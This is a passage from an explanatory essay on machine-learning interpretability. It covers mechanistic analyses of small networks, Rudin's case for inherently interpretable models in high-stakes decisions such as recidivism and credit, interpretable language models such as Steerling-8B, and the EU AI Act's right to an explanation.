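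Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only one circle in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors depended on the distance between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, compared with 100% for the ordinary transformer with three circles.

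Gradually changing how much of the attention was fixed produced a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other, and some networks may combine the two. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

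*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from certain sets of remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each circle in these networks narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. If the 59 numbers go round a circle 15 times, candidates about four apart get similar scores, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Combining several circles leaves one answer that scores high on all of them.

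Both descriptions can be true because they concern different levels of detail. The shared description explains why the networks need several circles, but it is not enough to predict that, when only one circle is left, one network fails on nearly opposite numbers and the other network does not. Whether two networks have "the same mechanism" therefore depends on what people want to predict.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reached a similarly mixed result on a wider family of tasks. One task was to find the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two given shuffles done in sequence. Mathematicians can assign a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each of the 120 possible shuffles so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The simplest assignment uses single numbers: 1 for a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps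 and −1 for one that takes an odd number. Two odd shuffles give (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the result must be even, which rules out half of the 120 answers. Another assignment uses four-by-four matrices and identifies the answer completely.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks look up the matrices for the two shuffles, multiply them, and favour the answer whose matrix fits the product. In their main network, removing the part of the activations that held the four-by-four product raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

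Chughtai and colleagues found this method in every network they examined, across seven families of problems and two designs. But when they trained 50 networks on the shuffling task with different random seeds, the networks did not all use the same matrices, or even the same number of assignments. They concluded that weak universality holds, because all the networks use circuits from one family, but that strong universality fails, because nobody can predict which of those circuits a given network will use.

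Even the weaker conclusion depends on having explained the networks correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on the same shuffling task and described a different algorithm, which uses smaller sets of shuffles within the full 120. Both teams had tested their explanations on the networks' internals.

### Same features, different behaviour

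The two clock networks also show that similar representations are not enough to predict behaviour. Both represented numbers as points on circles and gave the right answers, but they behaved differently when the researchers removed some of the circles. Networks with similar representations can also behave differently on new inputs, as a simpler case shows.

Suppose two networks have to distinguish ships from lorries, and both have the same two detectors, one for hulls and one for water. The first network outputs "ship" when its hull detector is on, and the second when its water detector is on.

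| Photograph | Hull detector | Water detector | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | 1 | 1 | Ship | Ship |
| Lorry on a road | 0 | 0 | Lorry | Lorry |
| Ship in a dry dock | 1 | 0 | Ship | Lorry |

If every ship in the training and test data is at sea, both networks get everything right. Any method that compares the activations of their detectors will show no difference between the networks, even for the ship in the dry dock, because they differ only in the weights from the detectors to the answer.

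D'Amour and colleagues found something like this in networks that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten networks from the same starting point, a network already trained on ImageNet, and changed only the random choices in the final stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The networks' performance varied more on a fifth type, absent from the training data, than on the standard test. Two networks were almost equally well calibrated on all four familiar cameras, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often patients had the disease about equally well, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth. Their features may have diverged during the final training despite the shared starting point, so the variation may come partly from different features and partly from different uses of the same ones.

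In this case, examining a network can reveal more than testing it. Setting the water detector to zero changes the second network's answer for an ordinary ship at sea but not the first's. An engineer could therefore discover the difference without a photograph of a dry dock. The engineer would still have to trace how each network uses its features, because both networks have the same ones.

### Several explanations of one network

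Differences between networks do not prevent people from explaining each one separately. It would be a bigger problem if a single network had several incompatible explanations and no test could distinguish between them.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The researchers tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its variables. Here, several algorithms could pass the patching tests of causal abstraction, and a single algorithm could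 match different parts of the same network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper from the same group, gives a minimal example of how this happens. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. To test a possible circuit, researchers set every neuron outside it to zero and check whether the output is still right:

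| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 0 | 0 | No |
| A only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Three of the four circuits pass. Preferring the smallest leaves two, A alone and B alone, and nothing about the network favours one over the other. If ten neurons copied X, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible circuits would pass, and ten of those would contain just one neuron.

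Setting the neurons directly shows which of the four explanations is correct. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. It would output 0 if only B mattered, so that explanation is wrong. The matching experiment on B rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons. The ordinary test was too weak to identify it.

Experiments can also separate different interpretations of the same neurons. In the network from the shapes task that counts properties, h₁ is 2 for a red box and 1 for a red cylinder. h₁ might be a count, or it might only record whether an object has at least one of the two properties, which would make the network's rule "at least one but not both". Both interpretations give the right answer for all four objects, but they differ on what should happen when h₁ is copied from a red cylinder into a run on a red box.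 If h₁ only records whether an object has at least one property, the output should not change, since both objects have at least one. The output actually falls from 0 to 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, as it should if h₁ is a count.

More patching tests can rule out explanations but may not reduce them to one. As long as researchers require a perfect match, an explanation that fails one test stays excluded. But Méloux and colleagues found that incompatible algorithms could survive patching tests too, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates. Two pathways may back each other up on some prompts and not on others. Kevin Wang and colleagues saw such a backup in GPT-2 when they removed its name mover heads and other heads took over.

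*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, in GPT-2 small, varying the settings of automated circuit-search methods produces many different circuits for the same behaviour. This is less worrying in one respect than the results of the exhaustive searches, because some of these circuits may be worse than others. The search methods may be unreliable even if only one circuit is right.

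Some researchers think that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not people can identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not reject this view, but points out that anyone who holds it needs evidence that singles out the algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do. That helps when one candidate is clearly simpler, but in the example above it leads to the wrong answer, because each of the two smallest circuits leaves out a neuron that can determine the output.

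The paper denies that a network has one correct explanation for all purposes, but argues that the choice of explanation becomes objective once researchers have stated which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure errors. For example, an engineer who only wants to compress the two-neuron network can keep A and delete B, but one who wants to know what will happen if A fails has to know about both. This practical view still allows for a fact about how the network works, because both engineers would agree on the result of every experiment.

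The main difference from Breiman's problem is that researchers who study a network can set any activation to any value and run it again as often as they like. Breiman's statistician could not rerun nature with one variable changed, so some of the rival equations might fit equally well indefinitely. Network researchers still lack a way to choose the right experiments from the enormous number available. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that, when several explanations have survived the tests so far, researchers publish all of them instead of picking one.

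## Must accuracy be given up to get an interpretable model?

When many models are equally accurate, it is hard to tell which one generated the data, but some of them may be simple enough for people to read. If thousands of models predict a disease about equally well, a few may be short enough to fit on an index card. Many researchers, however, assumed that a readable model had to be less accurate. DARPA, the American military's research agency, illustrated this assumption in its 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI with a curve that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose.

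Rudin, who calls the figure "phony baloney" in her lecture slides, objected that the curve had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubted that a fair experiment would produce such a curve. Comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would show little about interpretability, and anyone can make a model both simpler and worse by deleting parts of it.

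Her own claim is mainly about structured data, which means tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of past strokes. On such data, she says, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models, such as deep networks and boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), and simple ones, such as logistic regression and short rule lists.

She came to this view while predicting failures in New York's power grid. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models and correcting the data helped much more than changing the algorithm. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls that her first black box suggested repairs that made no sense, whereas engineers could find the mistakes in a simple model. The most accurate final models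 were simple. But a black box retrained on the corrected data might also have improved, so the case is better evidence that readable models help people find errors than that the finished model has to be readable.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, the commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Calculating it requires more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years:

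1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that COMPAS and the list had similar false positive and false negative rates in that county.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

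share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add conditions one at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that moment, and can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without trying them, and found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Some of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may therefore have come from poor searches for simple models.

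The comparison is weaker evidence about deep networks than it seems, because COMPAS is not a neural network or any other product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and in Rudin's view it is a black box only because its workings are secret. The example shows that a long questionnaire may predict arrests no better than three facts about a person. The list also had the advantage of being trained on data from the county where Rudin made the comparison, so it might do worse elsewhere.

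Rudin cites more relevant evidence from studies that compared standard machine-learning methods with interpretable ones. The two kinds of method were about equally accurate at predicting recidivism, across many definitions of recidivism and many types of crime.

A short list also makes clerical errors less likely. If people enter 1% of the facts wrongly, a form with 130 facts has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three has a 3% chance. Two models that are equally accurate on clean data may therefore differ in accuracy when courts use them.

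### Why a simple model might exist

Examples of accurate simple models for some problems cannot show that one exists for the next problem. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr tried to find conditions that guarantee such a model exists. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one.

They start with an idealised case in which a class contains 100,000 models, 1,000 of them good, and the simple models are a random sample of the class. The chance that a sample of 526 contains no good model is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 100 models are good, the sample must be 5,156 to give the same confidence. So the larger the share of good models in the class, the fewer simple models are needed before one of them is probably good.

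Real simple models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues prove a second theorem with two different conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model that makes similar predictions, and a small change in predictions must cause only a small change in error. When both conditions hold, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data used in practice.

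The argument depends mainly on the first condition, that every good model has a simple neighbour. If that is true, the best model has one too, and that neighbour will be nearly as accurate even if the Rashomon set is small. A larger set only guarantees more simple models to choose from. But someone who believes in the trade-off would deny that the best model has a simple neighbour.

Semenova and colleagues took 38 data sets from a public collection and, for each, sampled decision trees up to seven levels deep to estimate what share of all such trees had an error within five percentage points of the lowest. Even the shares they called large were around 10⁻³⁷%, because so many trees are possible, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰% or less. They also trained five kinds of model on each data set, from logistic regression to boosted trees.

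Wherever the ratio was large, the five kinds performed within roughly five points of each other, and they did about as well on new data as in training. Where it was small, all five were accurate on some data sets, but their performance differed widely on others. Simple models therefore do not match complex ones on every tabular data set, and a small ratio cannot be used to predict whether they will.

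Measuring the ratio is laborious, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends, as a rule of thumb, running several different algorithms and looking for a simple model if they perform similarly. Similar performance is a sensible reason to search, but it does not guarantee that the search will succeed. The margin of five points is also generous, because it would count a model that is wrong 15% of the time as nearly as good as one that is wrong 10% of the time, even though it makes 50% more errors.

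### Noisy outcomes

Rudin's more recent explanation for why simple models do so well is that many outcomes are partly unpredictable. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, sex and criminal record, and 30 of them are arrested again. A model that knows only these facts has to make the same prediction for all 100, so it will be wrong about at least 30. A model with a million parameters would do no better, and might do worse by fitting chance patterns in the training data.

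*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noise leads people to simple models. When noise makes complex models overfit, analysts notice and switch to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best in that class. But the best simple model matches the best complex one only if the added complexity improves accuracy very little, which is plausible when outcomes are very noisy but has to be checked for each problem.

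Credit scoring is one such check. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compare seven kinds of model on the competition's data, which have 23 columns about each person's credit history:

| Model | Accuracy over ten test sets |
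|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% ± 2.9 |
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |

An additive model gives each fact about a person a separate score and adds the scores, so a reader can see what each fact contributed. Here it did at least as well as the neural network. A single decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72%, and a program found it in 8.1 seconds.

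The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. Boosted trees relied most on an outside estimate of the person's risk. Logistic regression relied most on how much of their available credit the person was using, which the additive model hardly relied on. The additive model can therefore substitute for the boosted trees, but it doesn't explain how they work.

This is one data set, though Rudin and colleagues say that very similar results hold for many others. They limit the claim to tabular data with noisy outcomes. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on Rudin's keynote of the same title, adds her explanation that people missed this for so long because they blamed simple models for the failings of the programs that searched for them.

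In another example, from medicine, Rudin presents a score called 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in critically ill patients from five patterns in their brain activity and whether they have had a seizure before. One pattern counts for two points and each of the other items for one. A score of 0 means a risk below 5%, and a score of 3 means a risk of 50%. Machine learning chose the items and the points, and according to Rudin the result is as accurate as black-box models. But doctors had already named the patterns in the brain recordings, and a model that started from the raw recordings would have to find them first.

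### From tables to images

A short rule about pixels would be useless, so for images Rudin claims only that designers can build "some forms of interpretability" into a deep network without losing accuracy.

Rudin's main example is the prototype network, which her group developed for tasks such as identifying birds. It has an extra layer at the end that stores parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares each part of a new photograph with these prototypes, adds up the similarities for each species, giving some more weight than others, and chooses the species with the highest total. The prototypes and their weights are part of this calculation, whereas a separate explanation might describe it wrongly. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

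But a prototype network still does most of its computation in the same way as an ordinary deep network. Convolutional layers turn each part of the photograph into a list of numbers, and the extra layer compares those lists. A user can see that the network rated two throats as similar, but not whether the rating was based on colour, texture or lighting. Prototype networks therefore resolve Rudin's complaint about saliency maps only for the last step.

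Another of her group's methods, concept whitening, rearranges one layer of an image network so that each axis corresponds to a chosen concept, such as "bed" or "airplane". According to Rudin, the network is about as accurate as a standard one, and converting an existing network takes only one more pass through the training data. This method also makes only one layer readable.

An interpretable model can still be slightly less accurate than a black box. INFORMS describes how Rudin's team studied a black box that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. The team built a much simpler model that compares the two sides explicitly. It performed "nearly as well" as the black box, and doctors gained a warning sign that nobody had recognised before.

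### Language models designed to be interpretable

Rudin has not claimed that her argument extends to large language models. She told AIhub in August 2026 that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", and explained that nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. In an interview with Gulan, she compared how such systems process information to making a smoothie, because nobody can tell where any ingredient went. Other researchers have nevertheless tried to build interpretable language models, each with a different idea of what should be readable.

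One approach is the concept bottleneck, in which the model first estimates how strongly each concept on a named list applies to a text, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. To judge a film review, it might use "praises the acting" and "finds the plot dull". If the reviewer's main complaint is the soundtrack and the list has no concept for that, the model can't take it into account. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Newer versions, such as CB-LLM, add a second path for information that the concepts miss, and train it not to carry information about the concepts themselves. This can recover accuracy, but the answer then depends partly on information that people can't read.

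OpenAI researchers instead made the connections inside a model easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. For each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

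One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It needs only 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

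A second circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people could explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

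Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a given model size, removing more weights made the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger improved both, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that training a leading model this way is infeasible. Even with a small model, each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

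### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system labelled the training text using a vocabulary of over 33,000 concepts, and how the model learned to predict both the text and these labels.

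Just before the output stage, the model splits its final activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for many more unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The output stage is linear, so the score for each possible next word splits into the same three parts. If the word "goal" has a score of 4, the concept "football" might contribute 2.7, unnamed concepts 0.8 and the remainder 0.5. Removing "football" while keeping the rest fixed would reduce the score by exactly 2.7.

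That exactness proves little. The remainder is defined as the difference between h and the other two parts, so the sum would be correct for any set of concepts, however badly chosen. The important questions are how much of the score comes from named concepts and whether the names are right. During training, the developers randomly drop parts of the remainder so that the model learns not to depend on it. They report that in larger models, concepts account for more of each prediction and match their names better.

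They also tested the vocabulary by asking annotators whether the words most associated with a concept formed a recognisable idea. The annotators rated 27% of these lists as borderline and 17% as incoherent. Other annotators compared possible names for a list without knowing where the names came from, and gave the AI's names an average score of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. This part of the study covered only 34 concepts.

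Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. An ordinary model trained with as little computing power as Steerling would presumably also fall behind, so the gap does not show how much accuracy is lost to interpretability. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the concepts performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. Nobody yet knows whether this holds for the most capable models, which are trained with far more computing power than Steerling was.

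Readable concepts near the output may reduce accuracy only slightly, but the 8 billion parameters before the split still determine which concepts are active. If Steerling attributes a wrong diagnosis to the concept "pneumonia", a doctor learns which concept led to the answer but not why the model activated it. To find that out, researchers would need something like the circuit tracing they use on ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model, only that certain questions about an output will have reliable answers. This is a much weaker standard than the one a three-rule list meets.

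### A task without an interpretable rival

For some tasks, there is no interpretable model to compare. For example, Microsoft AI's MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right much more often than the physicians Microsoft compared it with.

No inherently interpretable model is known to do this task. A rule list or an additive model needs a table with the same columns for every patient, but here the system has to decide what to find out next, and the diagnosis could be almost any disease. Rudin's evidence about loans and arrests has little bearing on such a problem, where a correct diagnosis exists and better reasoning can find it.

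Microsoft compared the system with physicians and not with an interpretable model, so the result does not prove that the system has to be opaque either. The physicians' scores show how much accuracy a hospital might lose by refusing to use any such system. Measuring how much it would lose by insisting on an interpretable one would require building one and testing it on the same cases.

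## Do high-stakes decisions still call for inherently interpretable models?

Rudin thinks courts and banks should have to use a readable model when it is as accurate as a black box, and most of her reasons would hold even if people could understand deep networks. Suppose researchers wrote a complete and correct explanation of a network that predicts reoffending, and it was a thousand pages long. A judge with twenty bail hearings in a day could not use it, but she could use a list of three rules. Still, a network that nobody can understand might be the right choice if no readable model can do the task.

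### Typing errors, missing facts and secrecy

One of Rudin's reasons is that people filling in a form as long as the one for COMPAS, which has more than 130 items, will probably make at least one mistake. She reports that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS scores and have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail. Two people in identical circumstances can therefore get different decisions by chance.

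These mistakes are hard to notice when nobody knows how the score depends on the answers. Under the three-rule list, a 40-year-old whose file wrongly lists four prior offences instead of three can see that the error changed his prediction. With a secret formula, he would have to check all 130 answers without knowing which ones mattered. But the number of mistakes depends on the length of the form, not on whether the model is readable. An additive model with 130 items would have just as many mistakes in its input data, and a network that took its data directly from accurate records might have few.

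Judges and doctors also have information that the model does not use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who wrongly assumes that the score already covers the charge will give a violent crime too little weight. If another score did cover it, a judge who added it again would count it twice. With a points score, anyone can avoid both mistakes by reading the items, but the items don't show how many points a missing fact is worth.

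Vendors have little reason to offer a simpler model, because few customers would pay for three rules that fit on a card. They also bear little of the harm from errors. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a complicated score, while the company that sold it loses nothing. Rudin's other example is BreezoMeter, whose air-quality model Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. It rated the air as good while people were reporting ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why. The case shows how secrecy keeps other people from learning from a failure, though one failure doesn't establish that secret models are worse on average.

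Companies reply that people would game a published score. Rudin answers that people can game a well-designed score only by improving the thing it measures, as when someone raises their credit score by becoming more creditworthy. That is true of some inputs, such as paying bills on time. Others predict well only while applicants don't know the score uses them. If applicants who write in full sentences repay more often, publishing this would soon lead other applicants to write that way too, and the input would stop predicting repayment.

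### A rule against unnecessary black boxes

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies that sold a black box anyway could be held accountable, perhaps for something like false advertising. Developers of interpretable models could receive a lump sum instead of licence fees, and the public could then use the models for free.

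The rule would allow a black box wherever no interpretable model performs as well. It would probably rule out commercial recidivism scores, and possibly credit scores. Rudin warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society.

Rudin's proposed rule against using a black box where a transparent model performs as well would be hard to enforce in close cases. If a lender tests a model on 1,000 past loans and it is right about 73% of them, the margin of error is almost three percentage points either way. A vendor might therefore be unable to prove that its network is one point better, and a critic might be unable to disprove it, so the result would often depend on who has the burden of proof. Rudin puts that burden on the vendor, who would have to show that no transparent model performs as well. But nobody can search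 every possible model, so a regulator would have to decide how much searching is enough.

Her weaker proposal avoids this problem. Organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so others could judge whether the difference justified using the black box. A company might put little effort into the interpretable model to make its own product look better. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. A regulator could also publish the data and invite others to build a better interpretable model, as FICO's competition did for explanations of credit models.

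Readable models usually take more expert time and computing power to build. She considers this minor compared with the consequences of flawed decisions, which is plausible for a model that a whole court system will use for years.

### What do a judge, a doctor and a rejected applicant need?

People who have to act on a decision, or live with it, need reasons for that particular case, and they need to be able to check and dispute those reasons while the decision can still change. A judge needs to know which facts a risk score used. A doctor needs to know, before treatment starts, whether a system responded to the disease or to something irrelevant in the scan. A rejected applicant needs to know which information counted against her and whether it is accurate. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that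 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

| Need | Rule list | Post-hoc explanation, such as SHAP | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasons for this result | The rule that applied | An estimate that may not match the computation | Part of the computation, with gaps |
| Facts the person can check | Yes | Usually, because it names the model's inputs | Often not, because it names internal features |
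| The effect of correcting a fact | Anyone can reapply the rules | Someone with access must rerun the model | Someone with access must rerun the model |
| Time needed | Seconds | Usually seconds | Hours of expert work on a short prompt |

If people find an error in the facts given to a black box, its owner can correct them and run the model again. The owner can also look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision and tell a loan applicant, for example, that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Such a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly accurate. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. One applicant could easily pay off $1,000, while another would find it easier to work more hours, and the model has no information about this. A counterfactual explanation also gives one way to get the loan without showing whether the lender's reasons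 for refusing it were good.

An attribution graph comes closer to the model's real computation, but a partial account can miss the reason for a decision even if everything in it is true. Suppose a network refuses a loan whenever its score is below zero. Researchers have correctly traced contributions that add up to +1, mostly from a steady income, but the contributions they haven't traced add up to −2. The score is −1, so the network refuses the loan for reasons the researchers haven't found.

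Researchers can work with such gaps because they usually want to know what a model tends to do. If replacing an intermediate concept changes the answer as predicted in 70% of trials, they have learned something about the mechanism. But a loan applicant needs an explanation of her own case, and she can't tell whether it belongs to the other 30%. The same partial account might be very useful to a regulator or the lender's engineers, who could find that a model relies on an illegal factor in thousands of cases and correct the model for future applicants.

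The rule list meets more of these needs than the other two, but it doesn't make a decision fair. Its first rule predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested again. A defendant can see this rule and argue that a court should not judge him by his age and sex, though he may lose the argument.

### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that in medicine, reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody is sure why it works. They had evidence that these drugs helped patients, and London thinks doctors should be able to rely on a carefully validated black box for the same reason.

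In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified trust or protection from discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve those goals. For example, a bank can check for discrimination without looking inside its model by comparing the model's decisions for men and women with the same repayment record.

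The comparison with drugs justifies using a model only if it has passed similar tests. A drug trial compares patients who received the drug with patients who did not, whereas developers often test a model on old records that resemble its training data. Rudin describes a network that was meant to read X-rays but had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Such a network could do well on images from the same hospitals and then become less accurate at a hospital with different machines. Rudin says that either an interpretable model or an explanation method would have revealed the problem. The researchers found it in an ordinary network, so the case is a better argument for examining models before use than for allowing only interpretable ones.

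A model's overall reliability also does little to help someone who believes it got her case wrong. A bank has good reason to use a score that is right 95% of the time, but that accuracy doesn't help an applicant whose file contains someone else's debts. This problem matters less in diagnosis, where patient and doctor both mainly want the right answer, than in court, where a defendant is entitled to dispute the case against him. London's argument is therefore strongest in medicine, the field he wrote about.

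Rudin's rule applies only when the readable model is as accurate as the black box, so her view and London's directly conflict only when the readable model is somewhat less accurate. Suppose a black box is right about 860 of 1,000 patients and a readable model is right about 840. The readable model makes 20 more mistakes, but it could still lead to better care if being able to read it helped doctors correct at least 21 more mistakes than they would with the black box, without overruling more correct answers.

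It is risky to assume that people will catch more of a model's mistakes if they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The models were equally good, but only some people could see how theirs calculated its predictions. Those who saw a transparent model with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

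Judges and doctors have more training and more at stake than people guessing apartment prices, and a three-rule list is easier to understand than a formula with eight inputs. The experiments also didn't test whether people can find errors in their own records, which is the main benefit of a readable model for a defendant. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that staff will catch more of a model's errors just because they can see how it works. Hospitals would have to test this with their own staff.

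### What the law requires in December 2026

Rudin complained in her original paper that European data-protection law called only for an explanation, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's AI Act has since added a more specific right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them, if three conditions hold:

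- The decision was based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- It has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank could probably comply by telling an applicant that a model scored her application, an employee accepted the score, and her level of debt was the main factor. The article does not require an interpretable model or an account of how a network computes. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such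 as a medical device, which means many patients could not use it to get an explanation.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

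The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can invoke the right until December 2027. The European Parliament and Council do not mention the right where they explain the delay.

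The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use only if the systems' design changes significantly after the postponed date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that keeps its old model unchanged might never owe its applicants this explanation.

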